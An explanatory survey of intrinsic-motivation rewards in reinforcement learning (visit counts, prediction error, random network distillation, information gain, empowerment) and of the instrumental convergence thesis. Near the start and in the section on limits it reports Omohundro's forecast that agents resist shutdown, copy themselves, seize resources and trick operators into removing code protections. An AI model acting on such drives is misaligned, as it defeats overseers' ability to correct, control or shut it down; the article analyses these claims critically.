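# Intrinsic motivation and whether learning agents converge on exploring the limits of their environment

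## The claim, and what its terms mean

Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, as when a child takes a toy apart to see what is inside. The term comes from psychology, and since about 1990 computer scientists have also used it for learning programs whose reward depends on what they find out, not only on how well they do at a set task. Some researchers expect such programs, and perhaps all sufficiently capable learning programs, to converge on similar behavior however much their objectives differ. In their view, these programs will explore widely, gather resources and test the limits of their environment.

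Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave the year before, imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He predicted that unless its builders were very careful, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He reasoned that nobody would have to program this behavior, because a robot can't play chess when it is off, and more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal.

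### Agents, states and rewards

Most of the debate uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy specifies, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one.

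The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes its four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) giving the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) gives a small example with three states and two actions. In one state, an action has a 0.7 chance of leading to a particular other state and earning a reward of 5. In a different state, the other action has a 0.3 chance of leading to that same state, with a reward of −1. A complete table of these probabilities and rewards fully defines the environment.

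The agent's aim is to make its expected return as large as possible, where the return is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. A reward of 10 that arrives after 20 steps counts for about 1.2 at γ = 0.9 and about 8.2 at γ = 0.99. This matters for everything that follows, because exploration usually costs something now and pays later, if it pays at all. An agent with a low discount factor may have no reason to bother.

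A learning agent usually has to explore a little, because at the start it knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. Amin and colleagues point out that an agent that has seen only a small part of its environment will choose badly, while one that keeps visiting unfamiliar parts gives up reward it could be collecting. Many algorithms handle this trade-off crudely, by taking a random action now and then, without recording what is new or rewarding the agent for finding it. So the fact that an agent explores is weak evidence about why it does.

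### Curiosity as a reward

A task reward, also called an extrinsic reward, is the score a designer assigns to a desired outcome, such as points in a game. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own experience rather than on the task, for example on how new or surprising an observation is.

Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* traces the psychology behind the distinction, which is older than the computing. In the 1950s Harry Harlow proposed a drive to manipulate objects and K. C. Montgomery a drive to explore, both modeled on hunger. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploring is nothing like hunger, because it does not correct a deficit in the body. In the 1960s Daniel Berlyne argued that curiosity responds to novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity, which all depend on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. He also found that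 people prefer a moderate amount of novelty to either extreme.

An agent is intrinsically motivated when it does something for its own sake, though computer scientists have often used "intrinsic" to mean "coming from inside". Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a child doing homework. If she does it to escape punishment, her motive is external and extrinsic. If she does it because she hopes for a good job one day, her motive is internal but still extrinsic, because the homework is a means to something else. Her motive is intrinsic only if she enjoys the problems. By the same test, a search for food or water is not intrinsically motivated, even though the need arises inside the organism. A robot with a built-in reward for keeping its battery full therefore has an internal reward but not, in Berlyne's sense, an intrinsic one. Curiosity rewards an agent for gaining information, so if a curious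 agent also hoards energy, that needs a further explanation.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) defines curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of how the environment reacts. An earlier design of his rewarded the agent whenever its predictor was wrong. As the predictor improved, the reward for a familiar situation shrank and the agent moved on, which he described as boredom. But where the environment was random, the predictor kept making errors, so the agent kept earning rewards and never left. The 1991 design instead rewards improvement in prediction. It adds this reward to any task reward, and an ordinary learning algorithm maximises the sum.

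Schmidhuber tested a curious agent in a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The predictor's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where there was something to learn. The test used only one small world, and random search is an easy baseline to beat, but the result shows that a curious agent need not explore everywhere.

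Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, offered a typology of such designs, which their other paper develops under three headings. Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent predicted with what it observed. Competence-based rewards measure how far it reaches the goals it sets itself. Morphological rewards depend only on relations among the signals it is currently receiving, not on anything it has learned over the long run. Some researchers want a narrower term. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four recurring ingredients in the computational tradition: a learnable predictor of the environment, updates to it from current interaction, a reward that comes from the improvement, and actions chosen based on that reward. Schmidhuber's machine has all four, while an agent that merely tries many different things may have none.

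### The two versions of the claim

There are two quite separate reasons one might give for expecting agents to converge.

The curiosity version of the claim concerns agents that have an intrinsic reward for learning. According to this argument, such an agent will keep running out of things to learn with the senses and abilities it has, so it will do better by extending them. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) argues that curiosity creates a pressure to expand capability, because an agent may benefit from seeing more, doing more, delegating more and coordinating better with other agents and with tools. It also predicts that the study of mathematics and physics will emerge from agents that try to compress what they observe. The argument is about what agents have an incentive to do, and much depends on whether an agent can foresee that a new sensor would give it more to learn.

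The usefulness version says that agents with nearly any task reward will explore or acquire resources, because doing so helps them earn that reward. It does not assume that agents are curious. Omohundro (2007) gave an early statement of it in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have drives towards self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

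The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent may still not pursue a means that would be useful to it, which matters a great deal for the theorems about power. Bostrom disliked the word "drive", remarking that people do not have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so serves most of their goals.

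Bostrom was more guarded about information than the slogan suggests. In the usual formal model, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it minus the expected value of the best decision made without it. This value is never negative, but it is zero if the information would not change the decision, and the time and effort of learning can outweigh it. An agent that can ask a reliable expert may have little use for knowledge of its own. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The usefulness version of the claim predicts that agents explore only until exploration stops being useful, which may be early for some goals.

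### Three behaviours

The claim combines exploration, resource acquisition and boundary testing, but an agent can do one without another. A robot that maps a building explores it thoroughly and takes nothing. A mining program with a complete geological survey gathers ore without exploring. A robot that picks its movements at random may roll off the edge of a table without learning or gaining anything; Amin and colleagues list the repeated choice of unsafe actions among the drawbacks of random exploration. An experimenter would measure exploration by states visited or knowledge gained, resource acquisition by the stock the agent holds, and boundary testing by what happens at a specified limit.

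The sources of the claim do not support all three equally either. Omohundro's talk covers self-improvement, goal protection, self-protection and resources, but not exploration. He does say that intelligent systems will treat barriers as problems to solve, but these are barriers between a system and something that serves its goals, which is much narrower than a general tendency to probe limits. The curiosity version, by contrast, directly concerns exploration and applies to resources only through the extra step about capability.

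Exploration can mean coverage, measured by the number of different states an agent visits, or information gain, measured by how much the agent's beliefs about the environment change. A warehouse robot with a perfect map can cover every aisle without gaining any information. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) separates rewards for spreading visits over many states from curiosity, because those rewards encourage broad coverage even where the agent can already predict what will happen.

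*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which the option with more variety provides less information. A machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but its display keeps responding to button presses with changing digits and colours. The agent already knows the random rule that generates the digits and colours, so it learns nothing from them.

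An inspecting agent gets at most two nonzero readings in its entire history. Yet it has information that the playing agent cannot infer from any finite period of silence, because a silent alarm may still ring later. Scoring the two agents by the variety of their observations would therefore wrongly identify the playing agent as the explorer.

The same authors prove a related result for an objective that scores state visits directly, by how evenly they spread over the states, averaged across runs. In a separate environment with three states, one startup action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximises the objective goes to a random, uninformative state and stays there. These theorems are about the best policies in environments built to make the point, so they don't show how often trained agents go wrong in this way. They do show that a high coverage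 score doesn't prove an agent has learned anything.

### Four kinds of limit

"Boundary" is just as loose a word. Four things that go by that name need separate treatment.

The simplest kind of limit is the edge of the reachable space, such as the outer wall of a maze or the full stretch of a robot's arm. Another is a fault in the simulator. For example, if the physics program checks for collisions only at intervals, a fast enough object can pass through a wall. An agent that discovers this has left the environment its designer intended but is still within the one the designer built. A third kind is a point of no return, such as the startup choice on the alarm machine, after which no sequence of actions can restore the other mode. The last is a rule the designer sets about what the agent may do, such as a ban on altering its own code.

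A program can run into a wall, a bug or a trap by moving at random, without representing any of them as a limit. If a bug happens to raise the reward, ordinary learning will bring the agent back to it. To break a rule knowingly, a program must represent the rule in some form and act against it. Behaviour can be misleading here, because a learner that tries commands at random may delete a file its designer had declared off limits without representing the prohibition. If the designer has enforced the rule with a lock, a simple learner encounters only an action that has no effect, just as it would at a wall.

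Omohundro's forecast concerns behavior much more sophisticated than anything in a 100-state world. He argued that if the software a system runs on prevents it from changing its own code, the system will be motivated to break the protection, perhaps by altering that software, and if that fails, to persuade or trick a human operator into making the change. To trick the operator, the system has to model both the restriction and the operator. Boundary testing here means acting at or across any of these limits, whether or not the agent aims to. The term covers both the robot on the table and the system that tricks its operator, so a record of crossings doesn't show whether the agent aimed to cross.

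Points of no return are a separate difficulty because much of the theory of learning assumes they don't exist. This assumption, called ergodicity, is that every state can be reached again from every other. A maze with open corridors is ergodic, but adding a trapdoor over a pit with no ladder would make it non-ergodic. In an ergodic environment, the most an agent can lose by a mistake is the reward it misses before it gets back, so with enough time it can try everything without lasting loss.

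Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, as Yuan notes. In an environment with a trap, an agent can't do this in a single unbroken run. Designers usually solve this by running the task in episodes and returning the agent to the start after each one, so even a fatal fall ends only the current episode. This works in a video game, but a robot on a real roof doesn't get a second episode, so trying everything at least once would mean stepping off the edge and ending its exploration.

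## Rewards for novelty and surprise

The curiosity version of the claim depends on what exactly earns the agent its intrinsic reward, and designers have tried many formulas. Most of them fit into one sum. At each step the agent receives

r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

where β is a weight that the designer chooses. A large β can swamp the task: *What You Think is What You See* (2026), a study of agents that work from images and text, reports that weights between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best and that 0.5 distracted the agent. With no task reward at all only the curiosity is left, which is the cleanest setting for asking where it leads.

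A corridor of ten cells illustrates how the bonuses differ. Suppose the agent has visited each of the first nine cells 100 times and has never entered the tenth.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in its current state, including this visit. Some designers use 1/N, which shrinks faster. One more visit to a familiar cell earns about 0.1, and the first visit to the end cell earns 1. An agent in the first cell needs nine moves to get there, but it loses no reward on the way, since it earns about 0.1 per step whether it heads for the end or wanders. Even at a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 0.9 on arrival is worth about 0.39 at the start. An agent that plans with a map of the corridor therefore walks straight to the end, while one that learns only from past rewards has to reach the end cell once by chance before it has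 any reason to go back.

The reward for reaching the end cell then shrinks with each visit, to 0.71 on the second, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.2 on the twenty-fifth and 0.1 on the hundredth, when it is no more than the other cells offer. The hundred visits earn about 18.6 in total, whereas a hundred more visits spread over the other nine cells would earn a little under 10. The difference of about 9 is all the extra reward that the end of the corridor will ever provide, and an unvisited side room halfway along would have provided the same.

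Counting breaks down when states hardly ever repeat, as with camera images. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this with a density model, a program that assigns each observation a probability on the strength of what it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of an observation before the model trains on it and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If ρ behaved like a true frequency, it would equal N̂ visits out of n̂ in total, and ρ′ would equal N̂ + 1 out of n̂ + 1. Solving the two equations for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

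N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Viteri and colleagues give an example with four possible observations, in which the model starts as if it had seen each of them once. If one observation has appeared 3 times in 16 steps, then ρ = 4/20 and ρ′ = 5/21, so the pseudo-count is exactly 4 and the bonus is 0.5. A small jump in probability means the observation was already familiar. For this to work, seeing an observation must never lower its probability, and the model must learn more slowly over time, as Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) stress in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*. A model that learned at a constant rate would keep making large jumps, so it would keep treating familiar observations as new.

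A count measures how rarely the agent has encountered something, rather than how little it knows about it. This is why the policies that maximise this bonus on the alarm machine skip the inspection, at least over 64 steps or more.

### Errors of prediction

A prediction-error bonus does without counts. The agent trains a network, the forward model, to forecast the next observation from the present one and the chosen action, and the reward is the size of the mistake. Forecasting every pixel is hard, and most of the detail is irrelevant. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore had the model forecast a short list of numbers, called features, that another network φ extracts from each observation:

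r = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next state and φ̂(s′) is the forecast of its features. Pathak and colleagues trained φ on a separate task, inferring which action came between two successive observations. Features that help with this task describe whatever the agent's actions affect, and nothing in the training favors encoding anything else, such as a change in the lighting. They concluded that their agent would receive no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states.

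In the corridor, this bonus can differ from one based on visit counts. If the tenth cell looks like the others and the forward model has learned that a step to the right shifts the view by one cell, its prediction may be correct the first time, so the agent gets almost no bonus for entering a new cell. If the cell contains a red door, the prediction will be wrong and the bonus high for the first few visits. The end wall also produces a bonus for a while, because the model predicts that a step to the right will change the view, and here it doesn't.

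### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the predictor a question that has nothing to do with the future. They took a network f with random weights, froze it, and trained another network f̂ to reproduce its output on each observation x that the agent met:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f is meaningless, but f̂ learns to match it only on the kinds of observation it was trained on, so a large error marks an observation as new. In a test on handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained f̂ mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. In principle, a very good learner could match f on every observation, which would remove the bonus, but ordinary training did not produce such a match.

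The method uses this odd prediction task because predictions can fail for reasons other than novelty. The agent may have seen few similar cases, but the outcome may also be random, the network may be too small or lack necessary information, or training may have gone badly. Because f is deterministic and has a form that f̂ can match, neither randomness in the answer nor a lack of capacity explains the errors.

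The method became known for its results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game in which points are rare and mistakes are fatal. Bellemare's pseudo-count agent had reached 15 rooms. An agent rewarded with both the distillation bonus and the game score often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. It averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Agents rewarded with only the bonus consistently found more than half the rooms. Among the other games tested, the bonus helped greatly in Venture and Private Eye but made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris. In Pitfall!, no version of the algorithm found any points.

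Burda and colleagues reported a limit to this exploration. The last room of the level lies behind two locked doors, and the level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once. An agent has to leave two nearer doors shut to keep enough keys for the last two. Their agent did so only rarely and by accident, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh the points for using them.

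### Information gain

Counts and errors are stand-ins for learning, which information gain measures directly. If θ ranges over hypotheses about how the environment works, the gain from an observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior (the beliefs afterwards) from the prior (the beliefs before):

D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ posterior(θ) · log₂[posterior(θ) / prior(θ)]

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the tenth cell is a dead end or has a door to another corridor, and gives each an even chance. One look shows which it is and yields log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit of information. A second look yields none, although the count bonus would still be 0.71. If the agent had been 90% sure of a dead end, finding one would yield 0.15 bits, and finding a door would yield 3.3 bits.

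Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) turned this into a working bonus in *VIME*. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the weights of its forward model. On top of the task reward, it receives a bonus proportional to the divergence between that distribution before and after each new transition. Nobody can compute the true posterior for a neural network, so they approximated it with an independent bell curve for each weight. When *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) used a richer approximation and kept the rest of the learning algorithm the same, its agents explored considerably more efficiently on all three tasks tested. This kind of bonus comes closest to measuring learning, but it is also the hardest to run because it still takes a lot of computation and is difficult to apply to images.

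### The noisy television

Suppose the corridor contains a coin that the agent can toss as often as it likes. If the coin is fair, each outcome has probability 1/2, so every toss carries a surprise of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. A reward for surprise therefore keeps the agent tossing forever, even though it learns nothing more once it knows the odds. A reward for information gain shrinks as the agent learns. If the agent begins by treating every possible bias as equally likely, it gains about 0.28 bits on average from the first toss. After a hundred tosses split evenly between heads and tails, it gains about 0.007 bits on average from the next one.

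Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a screen of static that holds a curious agent's attention. Schmidhuber's first design had this problem, and several of the newer bonuses only partly avoid it. An exact count handles the coin well, since heads and tails soon become familiar, but a screen of static never shows the same picture twice, so each picture counts as a first visit. Distillation makes the prediction target deterministic, but each new picture of static is still a new input, so it can still earn a bonus. Features trained to capture what the agent controls should filter out a television across the room, but not if the agent has the remote control.

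In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, both with features from a random network and with features learned by guessing the agent's actions. Some of the agents still learned to reach the goal reliably if the experiment ran long enough.

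In their distillation experiments, Burda and colleagues found a natural example when they also trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge with a forward model's prediction error as its bonus. The agent scored 400 points on average and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent at the doorway could not know whether one more step would carry it across. This uncertainty never went away, so the agent kept receiving the bonus. The doorway was where a small amount of randomness had the largest visible effect, though an observer might have described the agent as fascinated by the boundary.

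More recent work returns to Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy, a reward for improvement in prediction. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train one network to predict the next observation and another to estimate how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the estimated old error minus the current one. On television static the two errors are equally large, so the reward is zero.

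They tried it on a simulated car in a valley, adding an action that froze the car and returned a random observation in place of the true one. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and recorded the share that each agent reached, averaged over five runs:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, features from action-guessing | 90.9% | 12.8% |
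| Disagreement among several forecasters | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The method in the top row collapsed, as expected when the agent controls the source of the noise. Rewarding improvement (bottom row) held up best under noise, but without noise four of the other methods explored more of the environment. In a three-room maze, rewarding improvement also did best when there was a noisy wall or a noisy action, and came a close second when there was neither.

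Hou and colleagues also claim that their reward rises and falls with information gain, but they prove only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that one is zero exactly when the other is. The proof relies on assumptions about the noise that few games would meet.

### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

The television maze was a side experiment in the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues. In the main experiments, they ran purely curious agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two physics simulations, a two-player version of Pong and two mazes. The agents received only the prediction-error bonus, without the game score or any signal that a game had ended. The researchers recorded the scores only to see how far curiosity coincided with playing well. They also compared four ways of encoding the screen for the forward model,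 and found that raw pixels worked badly in every environment and that a frozen random network did surprisingly well.

Curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used features learned by guessing actions, and in 70% when they used random features. They did worse than the random agent in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In Super Mario Bros., with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated robot with eight joints developed something like a walk.

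Outscoring a random player is easy, and Burda and colleagues suggested that curious agents managed it because people design games so that playing well leads to new things. In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out leaves a less familiar pattern, so an agent that seeks unfamiliar patterns will score points. The agents' success therefore reflects the design of the games as much as the agents' curiosity, and it gives little reason to expect the same in an environment that nobody designed to reward progress.

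The agents also tended to stay alive, although nobody had rewarded them for it. When a game ended, it restarted from the beginning, which the agent had seen many times and could predict well, so dying led to a state with a low bonus. The researchers had withheld the end-of-game signal because in Breakout a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough to produce a high score, and they wanted to be sure that any survival came from curiosity.

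This self-preservation is conditional, and we can calculate how much risk it allows. Suppose new territory earns 0.5 a step, familiar territory 0.1, and the way back from the start takes 50 steps. Ignoring discounting, an agent that dies loses 20 in reward. A jump that kills it half the time is worth trying whenever success would bring more than 20. Burda and colleagues make the same point in the distillation paper with a player who risks a game over to reach a suspected secret room. If the agent counted bonuses only up to its death, dying would mean losing all future bonuses, and it would become too cautious. When they counted bonuses across deaths, agents with no task reward explored more rooms. The same bonus would have favoured dying if each restart had put the agent in an unfamiliar level.

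In the Pong experiment, curious agents controlled both paddles. Neither had any reason to win, and the rallies grew longer and longer. The paper reports that the agents eventually broke the Atari emulator, the program that imitates the old console. After a certain number of steps, the emulator began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agents' actions, and the sudden change of colours ruined their play. This was boundary testing by the broad definition, since the agents crossed a limit of the simulator, but they reached that limit by keeping the ball in play.

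### Picking things up

Curious agents sometimes gather objects. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues put a simulated agent in a room ten metres square with one or two objects, such as cones and cylinders, that it could push and turn from up to two metres away. One network learned to predict the physics. Another, the self-model, learned to predict the first network's error over a set number of steps after each possible action. The agent favoured the actions with the largest predicted error.

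At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and its prediction error fell as it learned the effects of its own motion. The error rose again when the agent turned to the object, which is much harder to predict. The agent whose network was trained to infer which action had produced what it saw came to spend about 60% of all frames on the object. In control agents, such as one that acted at random, time spent on the object rose much less or not at all.

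With two objects in the room, the same kind of agent brought them together and played with both at once, but only if its self-model looked far enough ahead: it did so with a horizon of 40 steps but not 5. A curious agent whose network predicted future features never reached this stage, even with a long horizon. Gathering therefore depended on both a particular prediction problem and foresight. It is weak evidence for the acquisition of resources in Omohundro's sense, because the agent gained nothing it could keep or use up, only a richer source of prediction errors, since two objects can collide.

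Keys in Montezuma's Revenge are closer to a resource, since they open doors. The distillation agents trained only on the novelty bonus did pick up keys, which raised their game scores for a time. The scores didn't stay high, because once picking up an object had become routine, it no longer earned a bonus and the agents had no incentive to do it.

### What has changed since 2025

The 2018 results all came from small networks in simple games, and researchers have since worked mostly on fixing the bonuses and finding out where they help. Distillation has received the most fixes. Two equally unfamiliar observations can receive different bonuses because the random network happens to respond to them differently. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses this inconsistency by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which also lets researchers calculate how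 the bonus will shrink. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) replaces the single random network with a distribution of networks and tries to keep the exploring networks able to learn as the bonus changes. Both choices mattered in its experiments, and the paper warns that seemingly small details like these can change the results substantially.

Implementation details may explain some contradictory findings. *Never Give Up*, a method from 2020, multiplies short-term novelty, meaning unlikeness to recent states, by a distillation error that tracks novelty over the agent's whole life. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, which compares 24 intrinsic rewards in the same agent, Never Give Up was the best choice for Craftax, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools. An agent that explored with this reward and then practised the task for 500,000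 steps scored 15.8, against 5.9 for one that started from scratch. Yet when Hou and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description, it earned no points in 50 million steps of Montezuma's Revenge.

The same comparison found little benefit in most of the refinements. Averaged over nine settings, the gain was 17.7% for plain prediction error, 12.8% for the 2017 version with action-guessing features, 20.1% for distillation and 23.8% for *Never Give Up*. Modern agents already learn compact descriptions of what they see, so special features probably help less.

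Curiosity alone is also less effective in more complex games. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a test environment built on Game Boy titles, notes that curiosity could replace the task reward in simpler games, such as Atari's, but finds it insufficient for the Game Boy games. It instead uses curiosity as a search tool. An agent earns a high reward for reaching a screen unlike any in a stored collection, much as in novelty search, an older method from evolutionary computing. The best runs of one generation supply the collection for the next.

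An agent's ability to use its discoveries also depends on memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gave novelty bonuses to agents on tasks where they must remember something seen earlier. With the bonus, an agent reached steady success on one task after 0.7 million steps instead of 12.6 million, but on another task the bonus had no measurable effect. A control agent without memory improved only to chance level, because it could find the clue but not remember it. Novelty bonuses have also spread to language models, where *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies distillation to a model's internal activity while the model solves mathematics problems.

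None of these repairs stops the bonuses from fading, since fading is how they work. *What You Think is What You See* resets part of its training so that the reward does not run out too early. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, lists the ways intrinsic rewards fail to sustain exploration or produce more complex behaviour. He suggests that agents may need several complementary rewards and an environment with scarce energy, so that they cannot settle into one comfortable routine. If he is right, a novelty reward alone won't produce the open-ended growth in capability that the curiosity version of the claim predicts.

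### What the bonuses predict about limits

These formulas predict that an agent will move outward while there is something new to find, and that it will avoid death where dying returns it to familiar places. They predict no lasting preference for the limits of the environment. A wall that always stops the agent is among the most predictable things in a simulation, so a curious agent should bump into it for a while and then leave it alone. A hole in the wall would hold its interest longer because there is unexplored space on the other side. This is also why such bonuses appeal to people who test games for faults.

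The prediction has an exception where the limit itself produces errors that learning cannot remove, as the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge did. Haber and colleagues describe a physical example. If an agent presses an object straight down into the floor, the object stays put however hard the agent pushes, so nobody can work out the force by watching only the object. An agent rewarded for its errors in estimating that force could keep pressing indefinitely.

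The distillation agents are a harder case because their bonus was meant to avoid such errors. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often repeatedly put itself in danger. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!. Their tentative explanation was that dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

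The count formula shows how that could work. Suppose a leap over the skull succeeds once in 100 tries. After 10,000 tries the agent has been in mid-air over the skull 100 times, and the next success will earn 0.1, while a safe spot that it has visited 10,000 times earns 0.01. At that success rate an attempt earns only 0.001 on average, so the safe spot is the better choice. Once the agent has learned to succeed half the time, an attempt earns 0.05 on average. The bonus is still high because the agent rarely succeeded earlier, and it should keep leaping until further successes bring the bonus down. On this account the attraction to danger comes late and is temporary, though it may outlast the training run. Burda and colleagues described the agents' behaviour but did not measure whether it faded.

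## Rewards for control and open options

Unlike rewards for novelty and surprise, a reward for control need not fade as the agent learns, because it depends on what the agent could do next. An agent in a room with four exits has the same choices on its thousandth visit as on its first.

### Control in bits

The best-known reward of this kind rests on mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average:

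I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. Let X be the position of a light switch, up or down with equal chance, and Y the state of the lamp. If the switch works, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, it is 0. If the lamp does the wrong thing one time in ten, it is 0.53 bits.

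Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, so someone who never touches a working switch sends no information through it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, therefore took the maximum over every way of choosing:

Eₙ = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all probability distributions for Aⁿ

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting now, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's sensors read at the end of it. Empowerment is the most information that the agent's actions could carry into its later observations. It uses no task reward, whereas POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure, averages how well an agent can do over many reward functions.

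*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that an empowered agent does not follow the action probabilities that achieve the maximum. The agent works out how much it could bring about and moves to where that is greatest, without having to bring any of it about.

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single measure, empowerment, to cover several familiar ones, such as sugar for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, since each gives its owner more options. They counted only effects that the agent can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the result, this adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices it.

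They proposed that an agent can raise its empowerment by going where it has more control or by changing its sensors and actuators. In their experiments, they evolved sensors and actuators for an agent on a grid. A curious agent needs an extra step of reasoning before it has any use for a new sensor, but empowerment rewards the sensor directly, provided it shows effects of the agent's actions. Empowerment can also favour losing a sensor. If eyes use energy and the agent lives in total darkness, it does better without them.

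### Where an empowered agent goes

In a world without randomness the last term of the formula is zero, and empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps. On a grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, two steps give:

| Position | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of a large room | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against a wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
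| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| End of a corridor one cell wide | 3 | 1.58 bits |

An introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, also titled *Empowerment* (2013), does the same for five steps in a ten-by-ten maze. Empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore keeps away from walls and dead ends. The unvisited cell at the end of the corridor, which earned the largest count bonus, has the lowest empowerment.

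Something at the edge can reverse this. An open doorway in the middle of a wall restores the four cells that the wall cut off, so an agent beside it can reach as many cells as one in the middle of the room. If a corner has a panel with four buttons, each of which sets a lamp to a different colour, an agent there can still reach six cells with the lamp unchanged. It can also press a button and then stay or step to either neighbouring cell, which adds 4 × 3 = 12 states. The total of 18 states gives 4.17 bits, more than anywhere else in the room.

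The panel adds to empowerment only if the agent observes the lamp. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of what to observe explicit with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the state the agent seeks to control. If the sensor includes only the agent's location, empowerment in the corner is again 2.58 bits. Whoever defines the sensor therefore partly determines what the agent pursues.

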